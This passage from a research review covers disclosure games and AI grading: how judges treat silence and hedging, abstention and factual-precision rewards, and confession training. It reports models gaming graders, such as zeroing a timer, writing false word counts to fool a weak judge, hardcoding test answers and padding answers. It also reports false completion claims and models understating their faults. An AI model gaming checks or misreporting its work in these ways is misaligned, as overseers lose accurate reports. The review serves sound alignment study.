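| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

With feedback, the error almost disappeared, and senders moved towards disclosing every number except 1. Receivers were still guessing about half a point too high after 30 rounds without feedback.

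After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed some subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. Neither guesses nor disclosure changed significantly. In a VoxEU article about the 2015 version of the study, the same researchers had reported that such summaries improved both, so the evidence that they help is weak. Subjects may also struggle to apply what they learn to new situations. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which subjects had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

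A judge model that scores thousands of reports without ever learning how the work turned out is in much the same position as the receivers who got no feedback. Auditing silent reports and training the judge on what each audit finds would be closer to the feedback that worked, but a judge trained on reports about file uploads might still misread silence about something else.

Other good news can make the problem worse. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's private information. When the signal was more favourable, receivers guessed higher after silence and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, because the signal then influenced receivers but wasn't accurate enough to replace disclosure.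 A coding model's strong benchmark results could have a similar effect if the grader relied on them whenever a report left something out.

In some settings, people can become sceptical enough of silence to bring about full disclosure. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, sellers could reveal the quality of an item before buyers bid for it in an auction. Over several rounds, the subjects learned to play the full-disclosure equilibrium.

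### A receiver that makes no mistakes

Senders might disclose too little even if the grader were always right about silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) tested this in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* by replacing the receiver with a computer. Subjects played six workers with different productivities, and each could pay 100 to reveal their own. Workers who did so earned their productivity minus this cost. The computer paid each silent worker the true average productivity of the silent group, so naive receivers could not cause any shortfall in disclosure.

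In one of the three markets, the workers' productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everyone stays silent, each worker earns 483. The best worker can earn 507 by revealing, but nobody else gains by going first. Once the best worker has revealed, the rest average 458, and the next-best can earn 482 by revealing. This continues one worker at a time until only the worker with 200 is silent. The worker with 448 should reveal only if all four better workers do, so this worker has to think through five steps.

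Workers often disclosed their productivity, and disclosure rates varied between the three markets much as the theory predicted, but in two of them fewer workers disclosed than predicted. Workers who should have revealed their productivity made the wrong choice more often than those who should have stayed silent. Low-productivity workers, who had the most steps to think through, accounted for most of the shortfall. Benndorf and colleagues consider this consistent with people reasoning only a few steps ahead. Workers also disclosed less often when the instructions described the private information as their health.

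So some of the silence in games like that of Jin and colleagues could come from the senders themselves. The comparison is imperfect, since disclosure was free in one experiment and costly in the other. Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, describes a follow-up that cut the cost to almost nothing and added human employers who bid for the workers. Disclosure rose sharply, as predicted, but workers with low productivity still revealed too little, partly because employers bid less competitively for workers who revealed. A grader can therefore discourage disclosure by giving too little credit for evidence, as well as by judging silence too generously.

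Limited foresight matters less in AI training, because a coding model can follow the scores one step at a time. This makes the grader's mistakes more important, since the model can take the next step only after the score for silence falls.

### Salad dressing, restaurants and films

Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to use them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not, which is consistent with the early stages of unraveling. But unraveling was far from complete, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the fattiest of these dressings fell significantly.

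The lost sales suggest that shoppers had underestimated how fatty these dressings were, but they don't prove that shoppers were naive about silence. If unlabelled dressings contained between 10 and 20 grams of fat per serving and averaged 15, a shopper who correctly assumed 15 would still be unpleasantly surprised by a label showing 20. To demonstrate naivety, a study would have to show that shoppers underestimated the average fat content of unlabelled dressings. The laboratory game can show this kind of error because the experimenter knows every hidden number and every guess.

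In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants decide whether to publish their hygiene grades, which ran from A to D. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied inspection results from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of inspections under the new system led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, but among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often.

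Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of signalling and *countersignalling*, in which a sender stays silent to show that it doesn't need to prove itself. A restaurant that customers already trust gains little from displaying the same A as its weaker rivals, while one that barely earned its A has more reason to publicise it. A grader that assumed the worst about every silent restaurant would therefore badly misjudge some of the cleanest kitchens in the county. *False Modesty* develops the related idea that people may treat boasting about good news as bad news. Countersignalling needs another source of information, such as a reputation, to separate the excellent from the poor, so it is less of a concern for a grader that knows nothing about a coding model beyond its report.

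Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, a practice called a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) used cold openings as a natural test of how audiences interpret silence. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, studios withhold their weaker films from critics, and the data suggest that audiences don't fully infer that these films tend to be worse. This fits the laboratory results, but the cause may be different. Receivers in the laboratory saw a blank space where the number should have been, whereas someone choosing a film may not notice that there are no reviews.

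### Judge models and hedged answers

How judge models respond to doubt in an answer is related to how they treat silence about doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test using 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer was plain, confident ("I am confident that...") or hedged ("I'm not sure, but..."), and the wording did not affect whether the answer was correct. The judge model received a reference answer, so it did not need to rely on tone. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

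| Judge model | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Correct answers did best with every judge except GPT-4 Turbo when they didn't mention confidence. Nine human judges, who marked 100 answers of each kind, barely reacted to the wording. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

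Hedging an answer that might be wrong doesn't help the sender either. GPT-4o accepted 17.9% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 11.4% when they were hedged. At 50% confidence, a model's plain answer has about a 55% chance of being accepted and a hedged one about 43%. The plain answer does better at any level of confidence, so training against this judge would teach a model not to express doubt.

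The penalty can also change which model looks better. When Llama 3 70B compared plain answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%.

Some of the penalty may be defensible, because one of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict marker could reasonably take as a refusal to commit. Current judge models may also do considerably better, since all five judges are long out of date and larger judges were generally less sensitive to the wording, although GPT-4o was an exception on factual questions.

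Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found a similar penalty in simulated job interviews. They wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions. Both had the same content, but one included phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, and the models recommended hedging candidates less often. Instructions meant to reduce the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models remained as biased or became more so. An interviewer might have reason to prefer a confident candidate, so this is weaker evidence of grading error than the results on factual questions, where the judge could see the right answer.

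Neither study tests what a judge infers when a report leaves something out. But they show that a judge can reward silence about doubt without inferring anything from it, simply because the judge penalizes reports that express doubt.

### Language models as receivers

No published experiment appears to have used language models as receivers in a game like Jin and colleagues', where disclosure is free and all senders have evidence. The closest evidence comes from Mahmud and colleagues' persuasion games. Several receivers in those games were lenient about missing facts, but senders had to give something up for each claim they made.

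Studies of related questions suggest that language models can be very suspicious. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent has information about a deadly room and can warn the others. In 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, many of the models it warned expressed scepticism anyway. Claude Opus 5 did so in 84% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 60%. Agents that voiced scepticism entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. But a model could doubt what another agent says, as these did, and still fail to ask why a report doesn't mention large files.

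Language models have also refused to trust sellers who had no incentive to be honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets for expert services, where sellers know more than customers about what the customers need. In one version, no model acting as a customer approached a seller, even when the seller's instructions led it to offer a deal that would have benefited the customer. The distrust was mostly justified, since many of the other simulated sellers did cheat. These customers behaved rather like Grossman's sceptical buyers, but they judged the sellers' incentives and prices because the sellers had no evidence to withhold.

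A developer may be able to specify how sceptical a judge should be. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from historical criminal trials and asked them to update their beliefs using specified mathematical rules. Prompting alone was enough for large models to approximate the rules but not for small ones, though reinforcement learning reduced the small models' errors. The models eventually saw all the evidence in each case, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could apply such a rule when a sender had withheld evidence.

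A judge must also notice that something is missing before it can draw any conclusion. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what someone had removed from a document. The models of the time did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A developer could similarly give the coding model a report form with a heading for untested features. If the model left it empty, the judge would see the blank, as the receivers in the laboratory did.

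## Do models say less when their facts are graded?

Silence is easiest to measure with short factual questions, because abstentions are easier to see than omissions. In a long answer, a model can also say less by including fewer facts.

### Short answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask language models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without web search or other tools. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention or a partly right answer 0. They scale the total to run from −100 to 100. They tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but they don't tell it the size of the penalty.

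With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that estimated this likelihood well would have an expected total of at least zero. Yet when the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four of 40 after Google's new model joined the list. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and beaten the other 36 of those 40. The models could have declined more often, but even the one that declined most at launch answered 42% of the questions, and the next answered 65%.

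Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its score is 30 and its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%.

The testing company Artificial Analysis' announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, with a score of 4.8 and one of the lowest hallucination rates, 48%. In September 2026, with the questions unchanged, the *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. In the table, a model's share of wrong answers is its share of right answers minus its score.

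| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |

These leaders improved by gaining knowledge. On the original questions, right answers rose by 31 percentage points between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, while the share of questions declined or only partly answered fell from a third to a tenth. When Fable 5.1 lacked an answer, it was more likely than its predecessor to guess. Fable 5.2 was tested on different questions, so its score can't be compared exactly with the earlier ones. But the new set was harder for most models, so easier questions are unlikely to explain its higher score.

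Google's models changed in the opposite way. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in 2025, and two Gemini 4 models now share the lowest rate on the new version, 4%. Neither is in the top three by score, so each scores at most 64. Since they give so few wrong answers, they get at most about 65% of the questions right and decline or only partly answer about a third or more. The score doesn't show whether they know some of the answers they withhold.

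A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, and has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). A model this small can hold few of the facts in the test, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question. If it answered four questions in a hundred, three of them correctly, its hallucination rate would be 1/97, or about 1%, and its score would be 2.

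A grading formula that includes the hallucination rate can reward declining to answer more than answering correctly. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes Artificial Analysis's general index of model intelligence, allots 10 points to accuracy on these questions and 5 to one minus the hallucination rate. By that formula, Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 of the 15 points. Suppose it changed its response to 1% of the questions, all of which it now gets wrong. Declining them would raise its total to 10.28, but answering them correctly would raise it only to 10.25. This is because the hallucination rate is the share of errors among questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and a correct answer leaves fewer of those questions, so the remaining errors make up a larger share. The difference is tiny, and the formula still favours correct answers when a model makes few errors.

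### Training models to abstain

We can't tell from leaderboards whether grading made a model more or less talkative, because developers change many things from one model to the next. Training experiments give better evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. On short questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right was above 10%.

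After training, Qwen3-4B became much more cautious on a set of trivia questions without losing correct answers overall. Its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which is much harder for a model of this size, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. Right answers fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%, a small loss compared with the errors it avoided. About 12% of the answers it still gave were right, up from 4% before training, as one would expect if it had learned to answer only when its chance of being right was above 10%.

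MiMo-7B learned caution faster than facts. In the first 40 steps of training, its wrong answers dropped steeply while its accuracy hardly moved, and accuracy climbed only later. Caution also depended on the prompt in a model that Wang and colleagues trained. Half of its training prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction at test time, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether.

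A larger reward for declining can lead a model to decline nearly every question. KnowRL, a published training method, gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The model declined 93.0% of them, up from 10.2% before KnowRL training, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on the KnowRL developers' measure, which leaves out declined questions.

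When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training themselves, every run ended at an extreme. In four runs, the model declined between 97% and 100% of questions by the end. In the fifth, it declined 0.2%, even though it was losing points by answering. The fifth run combined an initial stage of imitating example answers with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) ten times lower than the one in the released code. The large swings are consistent with small differences in score compounding, as conjectured. But the same scoring rule produced both extremes, so nobody could have predicted from the rule alone which one would result.

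These short questions test how a model responds to uncertainty. They provide little evidence about whether it favours claims that are easy to check, because the grader has a reference answer for each question and can check an obscure date as easily as a famous one.

### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims. Graders usually have a language model split the text into separate claims and look for evidence on each. *Precision* is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Grading on precision alone encourages models to say less, since an answer with only one claim gets a perfect score if that claim is supported.

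In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with several versions of such a reward. The basic version divided the number of supported claims by the total number plus one. They could add a bonus for detail, which grew with the number of supported claims, and a bonus for relevance, which the model earned when a judge preferred its answer to one from the original model. The table gives averages over six question sets. The last column shows how often a stronger judge model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

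| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
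| All three, larger detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In every version, the model stated more supported facts than before. But with the detail bonus and no relevance bonus, it also scored well by adding true generalities that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance bonus reduced this padding, but it returned when the researchers gave detail more weight.

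Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their models. For long answers, their reward was 1 if every claim passed the check and 0 if any claim failed, minus up to 0.2 for a thin answer. The next table shows the number of true and false claims per answer, calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct. In the first test, the model answers questions about a document it can read, and in the other two it relies on what it remembers.

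| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, supplied document | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supplied document | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

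The number of true claims fell in five of the six comparisons. On general topics, Qwen3-4B made six fewer true claims per answer and about two fewer false ones. The trade-off was better in the biographies, because most of the models' earlier claims there were false. Losing some of the true claims may not have hurt the reader, since a concise answer can be a good one, but Wang and colleagues themselves describe very brief and uninformative answers as an evasive strategy for minimising errors.

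Wang and colleagues tried two ways to stop the model's answers from getting shorter. One rewarded the model according to how many claims it made compared with the original model. This brought back longer answers late in training, but that version had the lowest accuracy of any on all three tests. The other rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original's, and it did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's longer ones contained so many errors, even though the judge should have considered only informativeness.

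### Why the results differ

The way the rewards are calculated can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that each claim has a 95% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. Under Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, an answer with one claim passes 95% of the time, one with five passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. Even after the full deduction for thinness, the answer with one claim earns more on average than the answer with twenty. Under Chen and colleagues' basic rule, the same three answers earn about 0.48, 0.79 and 0.90 on average. That rule adds one to the total number of claims before dividing by it, so a single true claim earns only half a point and the model has a reason to make more claims.

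This explanation fits the results, though neither team tested it directly. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the plain share of supported claims and saw only a small difference in accuracy, but they don't report how this affected response length.

The two attempts to encourage detail differ in a similar way. Chen and colleagues' detail bonus counts only supported claims, and a small bonus raised the number of supported claims by 13% while lowering precision by only one point. Wang and colleagues' bonus counts all claims, so a false claim earns as much as a true one. Their comparisons with the original model's answers also had different purposes. Chen and colleagues used theirs to discourage irrelevant material, which is easier for a judge to spot than missing information because it is on the page.

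Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' results by retraining Llama 3.1 8B with the same method. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual requests, while Chen and colleagues had reported gains of about 20 points on both. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 per general answer, where the original study had found increases. When Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods under the same conditions, none improved substantially on the untrained model.

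This is weak evidence against the original result, because Amatya and colleagues could run only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. They also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly changed during their run, and they had predicted that the gain would be small.

Their data help show where the detail was lost. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the original model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. This cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 29.0. In the reproduction, the imitation stage cut supported claims from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography, and a short run of reinforcement learning left them at 10.1. The reproduction may therefore have stopped reinforcement learning too early to recover the supported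 claims lost in the imitation stage. Choosing the most precise of ten answers also grades facts and gives no credit for length, so the loss at that stage is some evidence that grading precision leads models to say less.

The results of other methods in the reproduction depended heavily on the grading rule. FactAlign rewards both precision and the number of supported claims, up to a hundred. Amatya and colleagues tested its developers' released model on 190 questions. It made more supported claims per answer than the model it was built from (32.4 instead of 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 instead of 14.7). But when they retrained a smaller model with the method, its combined score fell, possibly because they had left out part of the training data.

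At the other extreme, a method called FAITH shortened biographies from an average of 274 words to three. The answers had already shrunk to three words before grading, when the model learned to imitate short reference answers, so grading was not the main cause. FAITH would rank first in the comparison on precision alone, at 37.4%, even though its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

### Which facts drop out

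According to the conjecture, models should leave out the hardest-to-check facts first. None of the three studies tested this directly, because none sorted claims by how hard they were to check, but they do show how it could happen.

Under Chen and colleagues' basic rule, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of passing exceeds the current reward. If an answer has 29 claims and 20 of them have support, the reward is 20/30, or about 0.67. Adding a specific date with a 60% chance of passing would lower the expected reward, while adding a truism with a 99% chance would raise it. The rule therefore creates an incentive to replace specific facts with safe generalities, one of the forms of narrowing described earlier.

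Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind from a model they had trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factual precision. Across the model's biographies, the reward tended to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

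It is less clear that training made the padding worse. Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims from the answers, which cut the untrained model's supported claims by 12% on biographies and 20% on general requests. For the model trained with Chen and colleagues' full reward, the cuts were 11% and 25%. The model therefore already padded its answers before training, and the short training run barely changed the padding on biographies and perhaps increased it on general requests. The filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers checked its judgments, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its judgments that a claim was irrelevant.

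The same check gives better evidence that graders penalise truths that are hard to confirm. The two researchers independently labelled 300 claims using evidence from a web search. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims the automatic checker had accepted, but only 65% of its rejections. So about a third of the rejected claims in this sample had support, and a model trained against the checker would have lost points for them.

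Changing the source of evidence also changes which facts earn credit. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, they found support for only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. A model graded against Wikipedia would have a reason to leave out the other three fifths, even if they were true. But most of the models in the training studies had eight billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model that knew more might have less need to choose between giving detail and avoiding unsupported claims.

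### Saying what counts as finished

A grader can also change what a model claims without training it, by explaining what success means. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), the language model GLM-5.2 plays a text adventure in which it has to find a particular place and enter a secret token there. It has a limited number of moves and can stop at any time by declaring the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The game ends automatically when the model succeeds, so any declaration that the quest is complete must be false.

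Bronder ran six solvable versions of the game, each about ten times with one extra sentence in the opening instructions and about ten times without it. The sentence explained that only entering the token at the right place completes the quest, and that declaring it complete does not. Without the sentence, 18 of 59 games ended in a false verdict, mostly a claim to have finished, compared with none of the 58 games that included it.

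The sentence also made the model much less likely to declare anything. Games ending in a declaration of any kind fell from 43 of 59 to 10 of 58. Among those games alone, false verdicts also fell, from 18 of 43 to none of 10, though this is a much smaller sample. The model used its moves to test whether it had succeeded instead of claiming that it had, trying to enter a token in 42 games, compared with four before. It never found the right combination in either condition.

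For the coding model, a comparable instruction would be that the upload feature counts as finished only when a file larger than one megabyte has gone through. This resembles an open rubric, although Bronder's sentence describes how to win and attaches no points to honesty. The result comes from one player model in one invented world, with one other model narrating the game and interpreting the player's moves. Bronder warns against expecting effects of the same size elsewhere. Even within this system, three of the four versions tested gave unstable results when an identical game was repeated ten times.

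Another of Bronder's comparisons shows how much silence depends on the options a grader provides. In an early series of 40 games, the player could declare only that the quest was complete or unreachable, and it made one of these strong claims 38 times. When Bronder added "incomplete" as a third option and repeated the same four versions of the game, strong claims fell to seven and the player chose "incomplete" 28 times. The two series ran at different times, so a change in the hosted model could explain part of the difference. Bronder also leaves open whether the player chose "incomplete" out of good judgement or because it was safe, since nothing in the game could prove that answer wrong.

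## Does an admission cost the one who makes it?

When the coding model admits that it hardcoded a test answer, it reveals a fault in its own work, whereas a model that declines a trivia question reveals only that it lacks a fact. A grader that scores the work and the report together will probably mark the coding model down for the fault. The admission doesn't lower the score if the grader already assumes the worst, but a more lenient grader would have given the model a higher score for staying silent. This loss is a form of verification cost, and it tends to be largest for the most serious faults.

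Language models also understate their faults when nobody has attached a penalty to admitting them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a test in which models read an abstract description of a situation and estimated how often they would behave badly in it. Their estimates were 0.19 too low on average and 0.42 too low on one benchmark. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers asked about AI assistants in general. The models were making predictions, not admitting to something they had already done, and they showed little knowledge of their own behaviour. But that lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why their estimates were higher for assistants in general than for themselves.

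### A separate reward for honesty

Confession training tries to avoid penalizing a model for an admission by scoring the admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers a request, and the developers score the answer on qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. They then instruct the model to write a report that lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

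A separate judge model then grades the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. It works from the request, the answer and the evidence in the report, without a label for whether the answer actually broke an instruction. Its score is used only to train the report and doesn't change the reward for the answer. If the coding model earned a point by hardcoding a result, it keeps that point and can earn more by admitting what it did.

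In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people who turn themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime. The confession score doesn't reinforce the answer, so training creates no direct incentive to misbehave in order to have something to confess, although the comparison suggests one if taken literally.

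### Why honesty might win

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task would pass the tests 10% of the time and a hack would pass them 50% of the time, so training favours the hack. When the developers ask for a report, a false account might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can show exactly how it rigged the tests, and if the judge confirms that account more than half the time, the true account has the higher expected score. The judge can be easy to fool, as long as it confirms true confessions more often than it accepts false ones.

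They expect most judges to meet this condition because an admitted fault is easy to check. A judge may have to read all of a long program to find a hardcoded answer, but only one line if the admission gives its location. A model that cheats more blatantly can also offer more evidence of it.

Separating the honesty reward from the task reward reduces the bonus needed to favor admission. Suppose a coding model has earned a task reward of 1 by taking a shortcut. It also gets a bonus of B if a judge accepts its report as honest, and the judge accepts true confessions 90% of the time and false denials 50% of the time. If the rewards are joined, the model loses its task reward by admitting the shortcut. Admission then earns 0.9B on average and denial earns 1 + 0.5B, so admission earns more only if B exceeds 2.5. If the rewards are separate, the model keeps its task reward either way. Admission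 then earns 1 + 0.9B and denial earns 1 + 0.5B, so any positive bonus is enough.

In general, let R be the task reward at stake, a the share of true confessions that the judge confirms, and b the share of false ones that it accepts. With joined rewards, admission pays only if a is greater than b and

B > R/(a − b).

The required bonus rises quickly as the judge gets worse. If the judge confirms only 60% of true confessions and accepts 50% of false ones, the bonus has to exceed 10, and the report then counts ten times as much as the task. If the report and the task are rewarded separately, a small bonus still works.

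Separation can't help if the judge confirms true confessions less often than it accepts false denials. If those rates are 45% and 50%, for example, any bonus favours denial, and a larger bonus favours it more. This is unlikely with the hardcoded answer, since the model can point to the line. It is more of a risk if the coding model suspected a security hole and said nothing. That suspicion left no trace in the code, so the judge may find a confession no more convincing than a denial.

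### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to confess to misbehaviour, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which quotes a report from MIT Technology Review, describes a task that asked for code to solve a mathematical problem in nanoseconds, which is faster than any code could run. The model cheated by setting the timer to zero, then explained in its confession what it had done.

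According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

OpenAI's best-known figure, 4.4%, is the average probability that the model breaks its instructions and then fails to confess. Quartz reported it as the share of rule-breaking that the model doesn't confess, which is a different quantity. A model would have a rate of 4.4% if it misbehaved in 44 of 100 answers and hid a tenth of those cases, or if it misbehaved in 5 of 100 and hid 88% of them.

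The five evaluations of hallucination (stating invented facts) show both quantities. The table gives each outcome as a share of all answers.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated without confessing in 2.9% of all answers, which is about 7% of the hallucinations in the table (2.9/42.1). The four outcomes add up to 95.3%, but even if every missing answer were an unconfessed hallucination, the model would still have confessed to about 84% of its hallucinations.

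It also confessed to hallucinations in about a fifth of the answers that contained none. These false alarms matter because a model that admitted to everything would have a perfect confession rate. Barak and colleagues give some evidence that training didn't simply push the model towards admitting to everything. When the bad behaviour had not occurred, the reports looked much the same before and after training.

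### A judge that was easy to fool

OpenAI tested its argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The tasks asked for texts with sentences of specified lengths, such as a letter from a chef that alternates between 12 and 18 words. The same judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which the judge often accepted, so the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers as training went on. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. In the chef's letter, it labelled the first sentence "(12)" and then reported that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

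This is good evidence that a judge can reward an admission of a fault the judge would have missed on its own. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from confession training, because the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the same task training and no reward for confessions. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who has worked on similar methods, suspects the reports might have improved anyway, since a model that learns a hack may also get better at recognising it. OpenAI's researchers expected accuracy would have stayed flat without that reward.

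The blogger abhishuoza repeated the experiment on a small scale with Qwen3-8B, an open model. The confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while the model kept labelling sentences with false word counts in at least 81% of its answers. But a program scored these confessions by counting the words, so the result doesn't show that training with a weak judge would also make confessions more honest. The blogger also had to tell the model to write a word count after each sentence, because it didn't discover the trick during training.

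The replication also tested whether pressure would stop the model from admitting failures. One added instruction warned that a reviewer would reject failed answers and count them against the model's score. Confessions stayed about as honest as before and still improved with training. But when explicitly ordered to claim full compliance whatever the truth, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures. The warning carried no actual penalty in training, so the test doesn't show how a model would change if admissions did lower its score.

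### Admitting the act without the motive

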